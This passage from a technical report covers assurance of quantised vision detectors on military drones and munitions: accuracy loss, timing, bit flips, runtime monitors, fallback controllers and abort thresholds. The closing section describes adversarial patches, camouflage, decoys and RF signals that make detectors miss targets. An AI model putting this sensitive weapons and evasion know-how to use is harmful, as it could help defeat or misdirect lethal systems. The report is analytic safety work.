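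The 16-bit versions lost at most 0.04 points on clean images. They were also slightly faster than the 8-bit versions at every size, so quantising to 8 bits would have reduced accuracy without gaining speed. But the team used a desktop graphics card, and the 8-bit versions could be faster on an edge device.

### When compression harms only unfamiliar images

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, found a clearer case of damage that a clean test set doesn't reveal. They stored the weights of image classifiers in 4 bits without using calibration images. The accuracy of one classifier, DeiT-Small, fell from 79.9 to 78.9 per cent on clean photographs, but from 39.5 to 33.8 per cent when contrast was severely reduced. With three kinds of severe noise, it fell by about 4 points. In another test, which used sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, quantisation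 lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. These are the worst cases they found, so typical losses were smaller.

At 3 bits, DeiT-Small still scored 73.6 per cent on clean images but averaged 12.1 per cent across the four severe corruptions, compared with about 34 per cent for the original model. At 2 bits, it scored only 4.6 per cent on clean images.

The team then trained a small add-on to correct the 4-bit model's output, using only ordinary images. It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to low contrast, but less than half a point for each kind of noise. Results for another classifier, ResNet50, make these gains harder to interpret. Under one kind of noise, quantisation lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 0.15 points, and the add-on then raised it by 7.4. The add-on must have done more than undo the quantisation, and extra training may explain part of the improvement. ResNet50's tiny loss is also weak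 evidence that such networks stay accurate at 4 bits, because its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes.

### Quantised models that control a robot

Errors can build up when a model's output moves the camera, because each slightly different movement changes the next image. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested this in more than 180,000 attempts at simulated robot tasks, using four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models have billions of parameters and control robot arms, so the results are only indirect evidence about a drone's detector.

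The team first ran a standard set of tasks, then a harder set with changes such as new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise. They tested each quantised model on the same altered tasks as its unquantised version. In the table, "rounding" means moving each weight to the nearest available value. AWQ is a general quantisation method that uses calibration data, while ActQuant and QuantVLA are methods for robot models.

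| Model | Quantisation | Change in success, standard tasks (points) | Change in success, altered tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8-bit rounding | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| π0.5 | 4-bit rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | 4-bit ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | 3-bit rounding | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5 | 3-bit ActQuant | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4-bit ActQuant | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3-bit ActQuant | −1.7 | −8.4 |
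| GR00T N1.5 | 4-bit QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | 4-bit rounding | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | 4-bit AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Quantising the weights to 8 bits did no measurable harm to any of the four models. Simple 4-bit rounding measurably harmed only UniVLA, although the tests could have missed losses of up to about 2 points. The specialised methods did worse than simple rounding. Their losses on altered tasks were largest when the wording of the instruction changed or when the camera position changed, as it does throughout a drone's flight.

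The number of bits alone does not show how much accuracy a model will lose. Quantising to 8 bits did no harm here, but YOLO12 Nano lost 7 points at the same precision. Hu and colleagues found that one 8-bit wildlife classifier lost 19 points on ordinary test images, while another network for the same task lost nothing with the same conversion tool. The comparison is also uneven because some methods quantise only the weights and others also quantise the activations.

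In *LoopQ*, a version of π0.5 quantised with AWQ crashed when a single camera frame produced an activation too large for the 16-bit format. The crash prevented the remaining 68 of 500 attempts in one group of tasks from running. The model succeeded in 97.7 per cent of the 432 attempts that did run, and its average error in predicting movements did not reveal this rare failure. On a drone, the same fault could shut down guidance in mid-flight.

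### How to assure a chip without its design records

Suppliers of commercial components, such as chips, do not develop them to aviation standards and keep the development data private, according to a research report from the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2017). In *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware*, Dstl researchers Ashmore and Sharp (2020) set out how to build an assurance case for such a chip anyway. They consider it practically impossible to show that a complex chip is safe for every possible program, so they argue that an assurer should assess it together with the software it will run.

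The developers' assurance case needs evidence that the chip works both in general and in unlikely situations, and that the system detects errors and protects information. Some of this evidence comes from controlling the configuration. Settings for power management and memory can change a chip's behaviour considerably, so developers should document and justify them, and software should check them during operation. Developers must also control updates to the chip's internal code and access to its debugging features.

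Small manufacturing differences can change a chip's timing and power use, so Ashmore and Sharp recommend some testing of every chip. If the chip has a "safety island", an isolated section that handles faults, testers should cause failures elsewhere on the chip to check that the island responds. They should also measure whether recording data slows the main task.

All these checks could miss a hidden fault, so the system around the chip must limit the harm, for example with a second channel that uses conventional software. Ashmore and Sharp concede that engineers do not yet understand all these activities well or use them routinely. They also do not specify how much of each kind of evidence is enough, so an assurer still has to choose how many chips and faults to test, and for how many hours.

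### Timing, heat and shared memory

In *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) measured three detectors on a Jetson Orin Nano, the same type of module as on Scaleout's drone. At 16-bit precision, YOLOv8 Nano took about 21 milliseconds and 0.23 joules per image. RT-DETR-R18, a larger detector, took 59 milliseconds and 0.77 joules. RVT-T, which uses a camera that records changes in brightness instead of whole frames, took 136 milliseconds and 2.02 joules. Accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the 32-bit versions.

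Only YOLOv8 Nano, at 21 milliseconds per frame, can keep up with Scaleout's rate of one frame every 33 milliseconds, and that time excludes capturing and preparing the image. Chips of this kind also normally slow down when they overheat, but Ning and Vandewalle locked the chip's clock speeds, so their figures do not show this effect. If the clock slowed by 40 per cent and processing time rose in proportion, 21 milliseconds would become 35, and the drone would drop frames or fall behind.

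Other software on the drone can also slow the detector. On a Jetson, the main processor and the graphics processor share one memory, so a video recorder or navigation program competes with the detector for access to it. Ashmore and Sharp recommend first identifying every shared part of the chip, then running "enemy processes", which are programs designed to overload those parts.

The median processing time does not show how long the slowest frames take. For YOLOv8 Nano, 95 per cent of images took no more than about 22 milliseconds, but at 30 frames a second the other 5 per cent is 90 frames a minute. Some networks skip their later layers when an image is easy, so difficult images take longest. A drone's steering loop needs an upper limit on processing time, and testers have to look for it using the hardest images while the full software load is running.

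Compression can even slow a model down. Bukhari and colleagues found that every 4-bit model they timed on a Jetson AGX Thor, a larger edge device, ran 13 to 93 per cent slower than its 16-bit version. The chip had to convert the compressed weights before using them, or run slower code. Compression still cut π0.5's memory use by more than half. The same files ran up to 14 per cent faster on another NVIDIA chip, the L4.

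### Bit errors and different software builds

Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in a chip's memory. Suppose a chip stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers in steps of 0.047, so that a weight of 0.24 is stored as 5. Flipping the lowest bit changes the 5 to a 4 and the weight to 0.19, which probably does no harm, but flipping the highest bit changes the 5 to −123 and the weight to −5.8. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, warn that such flips can cause "silent degradation", in which the network keeps producing answers that are no longer reliable. They propose storing the highest bits three times, but their hardware is still in development.

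Two fault-free builds of the same model can also give different outputs, because computers round after each addition. Between 2,048 and 4,096, a 16-bit floating-point number can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1. If the software adds the two 1s first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050. A new compiler version, or a chip that divides the work differently, can reorder millions of such additions.

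Builds can differ in more than arithmetic. When Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit π0.5 file on two software engines, it performed about equally on standard tasks, but on altered tasks it scored 3.7 points lower on one engine than on the other. Exploratory tests suggested that about half the gap came from how the lower-scoring engine generated random numbers, and the rest perhaps from how it prepared images. Test results therefore apply to a model together with its compiler, drivers, settings and image-preparation code.

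### Which tests to repeat, and which proofs fail

Formal proofs usually apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network is a different mathematical object, and that an attacker could give it behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reports that researchers found inputs that fooled the ordinary 32-bit version of a network, even though a verifier had proved the real-number version robust.

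A proof about a network can still hold after compression if its margin is large enough. If a verifier shows that an output never falls below 0.2, and an engineer proves that quantisation and rounding never shift it by more than 0.05, the fielded output never falls below 0.15. Without a proven limit on the shift, someone must verify the quantised network itself, including the order of its calculations. File formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, do not record enough of this detail, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The problem also affects the small flight-control networks that verifiers handle well.

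Accuracy tests are much easier to repeat. Ashmore and Sharp recommend running every available sample through the operational software on the target hardware, or a carefully chosen selection if that would take too long. At 21 milliseconds per image, a drone's computer can process 10,000 images in three and a half minutes. Testers should include degraded images and break down the new errors by class and condition. They also need to recheck the confidence threshold, because quantisation can change the scores. A check of 1,000 images takes 21 seconds, so testers can run one on every drone before delivery.

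Timing tests need the final airframe, with all its software running, at the hottest and coldest temperatures in the operational design domain, and for longer than the longest mission. Tests of the complete steering loop also need the final build, because losses occurred in *LoopQ* even when the average error was small or the score on standard tasks was good.

The disagreement rate determines how much of the workstation evidence testers can use for the device. If that evidence supports an error rate below 5 per cent, and the device disagrees with the workstation on less than 1 per cent of images, the device's error rate is below 6 per cent under the same conditions. A claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 is much harder to carry over to the device. Testers would need about 3,000 independent images with no disagreements just to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that compression adds fewer than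 1 error in 1,000. The digit classifier that Hu and colleagues tested would probably fail this test, because it had 14 disagreements in 10,000 clean images.

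## Can the device detect its own unreliability and act on it?

Tests of the fielded build apply only to the conditions that testers sampled. A drone may meet other conditions in flight, with nobody watching its video to notice that the detector has started making mistakes. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the model's output is reliable. They also have to give the drone a safe action to take when the monitor raises an alarm.

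*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that the correct labels are often unavailable once a system is in use. Without them, a monitor cannot count errors as a tester does, so engineers look for changes in the images or the predictions. These changes suggest that a model may be failing but do not prove it.

### Why a confidence score is not a warning

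The detector already gives each object a confidence score, so the cheapest monitor would simply reject low scores. To see why this is not enough, consider how a classifier produces them. For each class *i*, it calculates a raw score *zᵢ*, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose a network can classify objects only as launchers, command vehicles or radar vehicles, and the drone flies over a combine harvester. If the logits are 6, 1 and 0, the score for "launcher" is 0.99. This means only that the harvester looks much more like a launcher than like the other two classes. The three scores must add up to 1, which leaves no score for "none of these".

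Many detectors, including YOLOv8, score each class separately, so they can give an unfamiliar object low scores for every class. But if the object produces a logit of 6 for any class, its score for that class will still be 0.998. A detector can also treat an object as background, but it learned what background looks like from its training images, which may not have included harvesters. The Air Force's experimental program was overconfident, which shows how misleading such scores can be.

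When the detector misses a vehicle, it produces no box or score for that vehicle, so a monitor that checks only boxes and scores cannot flag the miss.

### Scoring a single image

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input is unlike the data the model was trained on. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability: the monitor takes the largest *pᵢ* and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. An alternative, the energy score, uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

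*E* = −ln Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

An image with logits of 2, 0 and 0 and another with logits of 10, 8 and 8 both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.79, but their energies are −2.2 and −10.2 respectively. If familiar images usually have energies near −10, an energy monitor will flag the first image, while a softmax monitor will give both the same score.

Mahalanobis distance works on features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network calculates from the image. Before deployment, engineers run the training images through the network and record the mean feature vector *μ* for each class and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the features vary together. In flight, the monitor calculates the distance of the new image's features *h* from each class mean and keeps the smallest:

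*D* = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)]

Dividing by the covariance means that a small change in a feature that is usually steady can add more to the distance than a large change in one that varies widely. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image with feature values of 7 and 2 has a distance of 2, while one with values of 5 and 2.5 has a distance of 5, although its values are closer to the means. Quantisation can shift the features, so engineers should record the means and covariance from the version of the model that runs on the device.

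Almansour and Tonguz tested six single-image monitors, including maximum softmax and Mahalanobis distance, on the unfamiliar aerial photographs that had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy. They measured the probability that a monitor gives a random unfamiliar image a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. Maximum softmax scored 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance 0.77, the best of the six.

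They also set each monitor to a true positive rate of 95 per cent and found false positive rates of 83 to 88 per cent. Researchers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar images count as positive, but a monitor with these rates would be little use on a drone under either definition. If unfamiliar images count as positive, it catches 95 per cent of them but also rejects at least 83 per cent of familiar ones. If familiar images count as positive, it accepts 95 per cent of them but misses at least 83 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

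Even a perfect monitor of this kind would have been a poor guide to errors. ResNet-18 classified 84.4 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs correctly, so rejecting them all would have discarded more than five correct answers for every wrong one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn against treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe. Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would be unfamiliar to the robot but irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

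Models also fail on familiar-looking images, and these failures may matter more in defence. One open problem that Hodge and colleagues describe is objects that look like known ones but mean something different. A civilian lorry with a folded crane, for example, could produce nearly the same features as a launcher, so the monitor would be unlikely to raise an alarm even though mistaking one for the other could do serious harm.

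### What an ensemble costs on a small computer

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately for the same task. If two of them give an object different labels, at least one is wrong. With *M* networks, a monitor can measure their disagreement as

*I* = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*pₘ*)

where *p̄* is the average of the networks' probabilities and *H*(*p*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Suppose three of five networks put the probability of "launcher" at 95 per cent and the other two put "lorry" at 95 per cent. The average for "launcher" is 59 per cent, and *I* is about 0.48. If all five had put "launcher" at 59 per cent, the average would be the same but *I* would be zero, because the networks would agree that the image is ambiguous.

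This information takes a lot of computing time to produce. At 30 frames a second, the computer has 33 milliseconds per frame. If the detector uses 25 of them, 8 remain for preparing the image, tracking, navigation and monitoring. Five such detectors running one after another need 125 milliseconds, which cuts the rate to 8 frames a second. A platform flying at 30 metres a second then moves 3.75 metres between frames instead of 1 metre.

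A chip with more processing units might run the networks in parallel, but it would still need enough power for all of them. Ning and Vandewalle measured 0.23 joules per image for YOLOv8 Nano. At that rate, five copies running at 30 frames a second would draw about 35 watts, which is more than the Jetson Orin Nano's highest power setting of 25 watts.

Engineers could instead run the four extra networks in the time left over in each frame. If all 8 spare milliseconds were available, the extra 100 milliseconds of work would take 13 frames. The drone would keep its normal frame rate and get the ensemble's result every 0.43 seconds, or every 13 metres. That might be enough during a search but not in the last seconds of an attack.

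Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, each time with different parts switched off at random. It uses less memory than an ensemble but doesn't save time. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and dropout insufficient for most safety-critical use during operation, though suitable for checks before deployment and for lower-risk systems. The networks in an ensemble can also make the same mistakes. For example, five networks trained on the same desert images may all give wrong outputs with high confidence when they process images of snow.

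Single-image scores are far faster to compute. Almansour and Tonguz measured 0.25 milliseconds for maximum softmax and 3.7 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance. Those times exclude the network's calculation of the features and were measured on a data-centre chip, the Tesla T4, so a drone's module would probably take longer. Few of the papers that Hodge and colleagues reviewed report run times, and even fewer report worst-case times, which matter most for a steering loop.

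### False alarms at 30 frames a second

If engineers set a monitor's threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar frames trigger an alarm, a drone processing 30 frames a second will raise 1.5 false alarms a second, or 90 in a one-minute flight. The drone could not complete a mission if it aborted at every alarm.

One remedy is to abort only after five alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and a false abort would happen about once in 30 hours of flight. Five frames take 167 milliseconds, during which a platform moving at 30 metres a second covers 5 metres.

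But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch of glare that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 5 per cent, but each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. A new run of false alarms then begins in 0.5 per cent of frames, and about two-thirds of these runs last at least five frames. The drone would abort about once every 10 seconds instead of once every 30 hours.

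Waiting for five consecutive alarms also delays real warnings. If a monitor flags 60 per cent of frames when the detector is failing, and those frames are independent, five in a row take an average of 30 frames to appear, or about one second, during which the platform flies 30 metres.

Similar frames can also be useful, because a real vehicle cannot change abruptly between them. A tracker can compare the change in estimated distance *Z* with the largest change that is physically possible:

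|*Z*ₜ − *Z*ₜ₋₁| > *v*Δ*t* + *e*

Here *v* is the highest possible closing speed, Δ*t* is the time between frames and *e* is an allowance for measurement error. Suppose a wrong class label doubles the distance estimate from 100 to 200 metres between frames. At a closing speed of 30 metres a second, the true distance can change by only 1 metre per frame, so the estimate fails the check even with an allowance of 10 metres. The check takes only a few arithmetic operations.

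Similar checks can look for boxes with implausible shapes, or for objects that repeatedly appear and vanish. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that these methods tend to be highly specific to one application. Like a tracker, they miss errors that persist from frame to frame.

### Testing a whole window of frames

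Another approach is to collect many values and test whether they could have come from the training data. SafeML is a family of such methods. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one set into the other. For two equally large sets of single numbers, software sorts both and averages the differences:

*W* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*x*₍ᵢ₎ − *y*₍ᵢ₎|

If the training images have brightness values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the live ones have 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the distance is 0.3. To judge whether that is unusual, the software draws *B* random samples from the training data and counts how many are at least as far from the full training set as the live data are:

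*p* = (number of random samples with *W* ≥ *W*_live) / *B*

If only 3 of 1,000 random samples are that far away, *p* is 0.003. With a threshold of 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to a traffic-sign classifier for a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. The test used single images rather than a window of frames, and compared the pixel values in each colour channel with those in training images of the predicted class. In the two misclassified examples that the paper details, it flagged all three channels. Although speed and distance were normal, an alarm raised the estimated probability of a critical machine-learning failure from 4 to 54 per cent, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious form of cruise control.

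These examples show how an alarm can change a vehicle's behaviour, but not how reliable the alarms are. A monitor that flagged every image would have caught the same two errors. Arshadizadeh and colleagues chose misclassified images for the main test and acknowledge that SafeML missed some errors. Two of the eight flagged cases they list had been classified correctly.

The description is also unclear about when the software raises an alarm. In the formula, it does so if any one colour channel has a *p*-value of 0.01 or less, but one sentence of the explanation requires all three to meet that threshold. If the channels were independent, the first rule would falsely flag about 3 per cent of familiar images and the second would flag one in a million. Real colour channels are closely related, so the difference would be smaller, but an assurer would still need to know which rule the software used.

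Almansour and Tonguz tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 images with several statistical tests. The tests generally detected the change more often with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test already had a high detection rate at 16 images, while the test based on Hellinger distance had a low rate in small windows. At 30 frames a second, the three windows take about 0.5, 1.1 and 2.1 seconds to fill, so a platform flying at 30 metres a second covers 16, 32 or 64 metres before the test can begin. Almansour and Tonguz's timings do not include this delay.

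Window tests can also raise false alarms on drone video. A window of 32 consecutive frames may show one second of the same field, while the training set contains hundreds of places. The frames could trigger the test because they really do differ from a random sample of the training data, even if the detector works perfectly in that field. Engineers can reduce such false alarms by setting the threshold from complete recorded flights instead of shuffled images. Window tests are then most useful for lasting changes, such as dirt on the lens or arrival in a new region, but they are too slow for the final phase of an attack.

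### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared different kinds of monitor on the task of finding a runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used YOLOv5 Nano, an older relative of the model on Scaleout's drone, and 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity) with those of the training images. The last flagged raw detector outputs outside the ranges seen with correct detections. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, is the percentage of accepted results that were wrong.

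| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Detector outputs | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together nearly halved the number of accepted errors, but mostly by rejecting many images. The error rate among accepted results fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left accepted errors in about 12 per cent of all images, not much more than the 10.5 per cent with the monitors. The position monitor is meant to enforce the stated conditions, so rejecting a correct result outside them is not in itself a fault. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject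 too many correct results for safety-critical use.

The team then degraded the images. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and the image-property monitor rejected every image. The output monitor caught fewer than 6 per cent of the errors. It depends on the detector's own calculations, so noise that disrupts the detector can disrupt the monitor too. Under the lightest noise, the image-property monitor still rejected 99.8 per cent of images, although the detector was right on about two-thirds of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector failed on 38.6 per cent of images, and the image-property monitor caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points.

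Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections in degraded conditions because they consider such conditions rare in practice. That may be true of landings, but smoke, dust and cheap cameras are common in war.

Engineers can verify the position monitor by conventional means because it applies written rules to a few measured quantities. Shaya proposes a similar check that compares a radar's viewing angle with those of the nearest training images. Such rules depend on accurate measurements, however, and a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not know its position accurately enough to apply them.

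The monitor also needs testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent of the detector's errors, testers need to see it catch 29 independent errors without missing any. If the detector makes an error in one attack in 100, collecting 29 errors takes about 2,900 attacks. Testers can provoke errors with fog or camouflage, but the result may not apply to errors with other causes.

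### Handing control to a simpler function

Monitoring works better when the danger is something sensors can measure, such as height or distance from a boundary. In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted function takes over when an untrusted one nears a safety limit. On a drone, the untrusted function might be a neural network that steers. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes how both functions receive the sensor data and calculate commands continuously. A decision module sends the untrusted function's commands to the motors until it detects a safety violation, then switches to the trusted function's. The trusted function performs less well, but it is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively.

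Crewed aircraft use the same idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Auto GCAS keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup, a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room. Suppose a multirotor drone must not cross a boundary, and its backup is to brake to a hover. It has to switch at a distance of at least

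*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before braking starts, *a* is its deceleration and *e* is the possible error in its position. At 30 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the distance is 9 + 75 + 5 = 89 metres. At 20 metres a second it is only about 44.

A fixed-wing drone cannot stop, so it has to turn. In a level turn at 30 metres a second with a 45-degree bank, its radius is about 92 metres. Adding the same delay and position error gives 106 metres, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

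The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If a tailwind or a heavy load cut the multirotor's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 127 metres to stop and could overshoot the boundary by 38 metres. Engineers therefore have to use the worst values they expect, which makes the backup take over earlier and more often. An assurer can check each value with a flight test, which is far easier than checking millions of network weights.

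Engineers can prove in advance that the backup works from every state inside a recovery region, and have the system switch to the backup at the region's edge. Alternatively, the drone's computer can check each command in flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In the multirotor example, suppose the drone is 100 metres from the boundary and the network's command would take it 15 metres closer. Stopping from there would need 89 metres, but only 85 would remain, so the computer rejects the command and follows the last plan it found to be safe. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, and the design provably prevented collisions.

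The Department of Defense lists runtime assurance among its methods for testing autonomous systems. A trusted backup can let testers fly an unproven controller with less risk to people on the range. A height check could also, in principle, keep a drone from hitting a building on its route, as one apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, but only if the drone's map showed the building or its sensors detected it.

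### Why no backup can confirm a target

The same design does not work for target identity, because a drone can measure its distance from a boundary but has no sensor that measures whether an object is a launcher. The backup would have to be a recogniser simpler and more trustworthy than the detector, and if engineers had one, they would use it as the detector. Dario and colleagues likewise see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for computer vision in general.

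A monitor that checks a written rule can fail too, because it usually relies on another learned component to decide when the rule is true. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, explain that this applies even to a rule such as "the robot is near the obstacle". They propose using a large pretrained vision network to compare features of the live image with those of reference images. If the features are close enough, the rule counts as satisfied. In one of their examples the limit is 0.409, and the distance rises over four steps from 0.327 to 0.427, so the monitor raises an alarm at the last step. This method makes rules about images easier to write, but checking them still depends on a learned network, which also has to fit on the device.

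Simple checks can reject some targets but cannot confirm any. Suppose a drone 100 metres above flat ground sees an object 30 degrees below the horizon. From the height and angle, the software can calculate that the object is 200 metres away without using the detector's label. If the object appears 15 pixels tall through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is roughly 3 metres tall, so the software can reject the label "4-metre launcher". The same check cannot distinguish a 4-metre launcher from a 4-metre lorry. Limits on area and time, or a list of protected places, similarly restrict where and when a mistake can happen but do not correct the detector's classifications.

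### When is it safe to abort?

A detector that helps an analyst can easily fall back to marking its results as unreliable or producing none. A reconnaissance drone can climb, hover or go home. The usual safe fallback for a munition is not to strike, but it still has to land somewhere. Even with its warhead disarmed, a 10-kilogram munition falling at 30 metres a second has 4,500 joules of kinetic energy, enough to kill a person.

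Late in an attack, aborting may achieve very little. A munition 50 metres from its target at 30 metres a second has 1.7 seconds left. If it needs 0.3 seconds to react and then banks at 45 degrees, it will pass only about 9 metres to the side. That may still be within the warhead's lethal radius, and the new flight path may lead towards people who were not in danger before. Engineers need to set the last point at which an abort is still useful and make sure the monitor can reach a decision before it. At 30 frames a second, the munition would travel 64 metres while a monitor collected the 64 frames it needed.

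The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the detector. Fog, for example, may both trigger an alarm and stop a drone that navigates by camera from returning home. A fallback for fog needs sensors that work in fog, such as a barometer and motion sensors, and a manoeuvre that does not require an accurate position, such as climbing.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to give robots better options when something goes wrong. While the flight is still going well, the system uses a vision-language model to find possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, and stores their coordinates. It does this in advance because each query can take several seconds, in which a drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover 90 metres or more. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the system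 retrieves the coordinates, and a planner looks for a route that avoids hazards such as people or fire.

The vision-language model sometimes proposed landing places near people or cars. The hazard check meant to catch such mistakes is also a learned component. On data from a walking robot, its average accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions ranged from 66 to 90 per cent, depending on which language model the team used to compare them. Such a system can offer more choices than a preset manoeuvre, but it is not the trusted backup that runtime assurance requires.

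Aborting is sometimes more dangerous than continuing. If an interceptor breaks off its approach to an attack drone, the drone may get through. An unmanned vehicle that stops on a road under fire can block the vehicles behind it. The right threshold for aborting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a commander considers a wrong strike 100 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the weapon should hold fire whenever the probability of error exceeds about 1 per cent. To apply that rule, the monitor has to produce a probability of error. Engineers can only turn the scores described here into probabilities by calibrating them on labelled images from similar conditions, which they do not have when conditions are unfamiliar.

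## What changes when an adversary wants the system to fail?

An adversary can change the conditions in response to the system. For example, an enemy who learns that a detector misses vehicles under white netting can put white netting on every vehicle. Natural conditions such as snow do not respond to a detector's weaknesses in this way, so a failure rate measured in them sets no upper limit on the failure rate against an adversary.

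A failure rate calculated from an operational profile is a weighted average of the rates in different conditions, λᵢ. An enemy cannot control the sun but can control what covers a vehicle and where it parks. If the enemy could choose the condition freely, the average would give way to a maximum:

worst rate = max λᵢ, over every condition *i* the enemy can create

Suppose a detector misses every vehicle that has a certain pattern of tarpaulin on its roof, and 1 vehicle in 10,000 has it by chance. The pattern adds 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, and there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 test attacks would never include it. If the enemy discovers the pattern and copies it onto every vehicle, the detector will miss them all, even though its software has not changed.

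An enemy with a copy of the detector can search for such weaknesses quickly. If each new pattern had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. Testing each pattern on one image, at 21 milliseconds per image, would take about a minute in total.

### Nets, decoys, signals and poisoned data

Concealment and decoys are much older than computer vision. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that cheap ways to hide a vehicle or fake one already exist, so a pattern designed to fool a detector matters only if it works better. A good dummy launcher can defeat a weapon even when the detector does what its developers trained it to do and labels the dummy "launcher". If an army sets out three dummies for each real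 launcher and the software cannot tell them apart, about three-quarters of the munitions will hit dummies.

An adversarial input is an object or signal that an opponent uses to make a model err. Much of the research is on printed patterns, usually called patches, which can suppress a detection or create a false one. Other research covers clothing; *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage meant to hide soldiers from drone-mounted detectors while still blending into the surroundings, and claims that it significantly reduced detection rates across eight detectors.

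Opponents can also interfere with a sensor directly, for example by jamming satellite navigation or shining a bright light into a camera. Switching to another kind of sensor may not solve the problem. Some air defences find drones by turning radio signals into images and running an ordinary object detector on them. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) reports that a specially designed signal, transmitted alongside normal radio traffic, made such detectors miss a common quadcopter. Random noise had a negligible effect in the digital tests.

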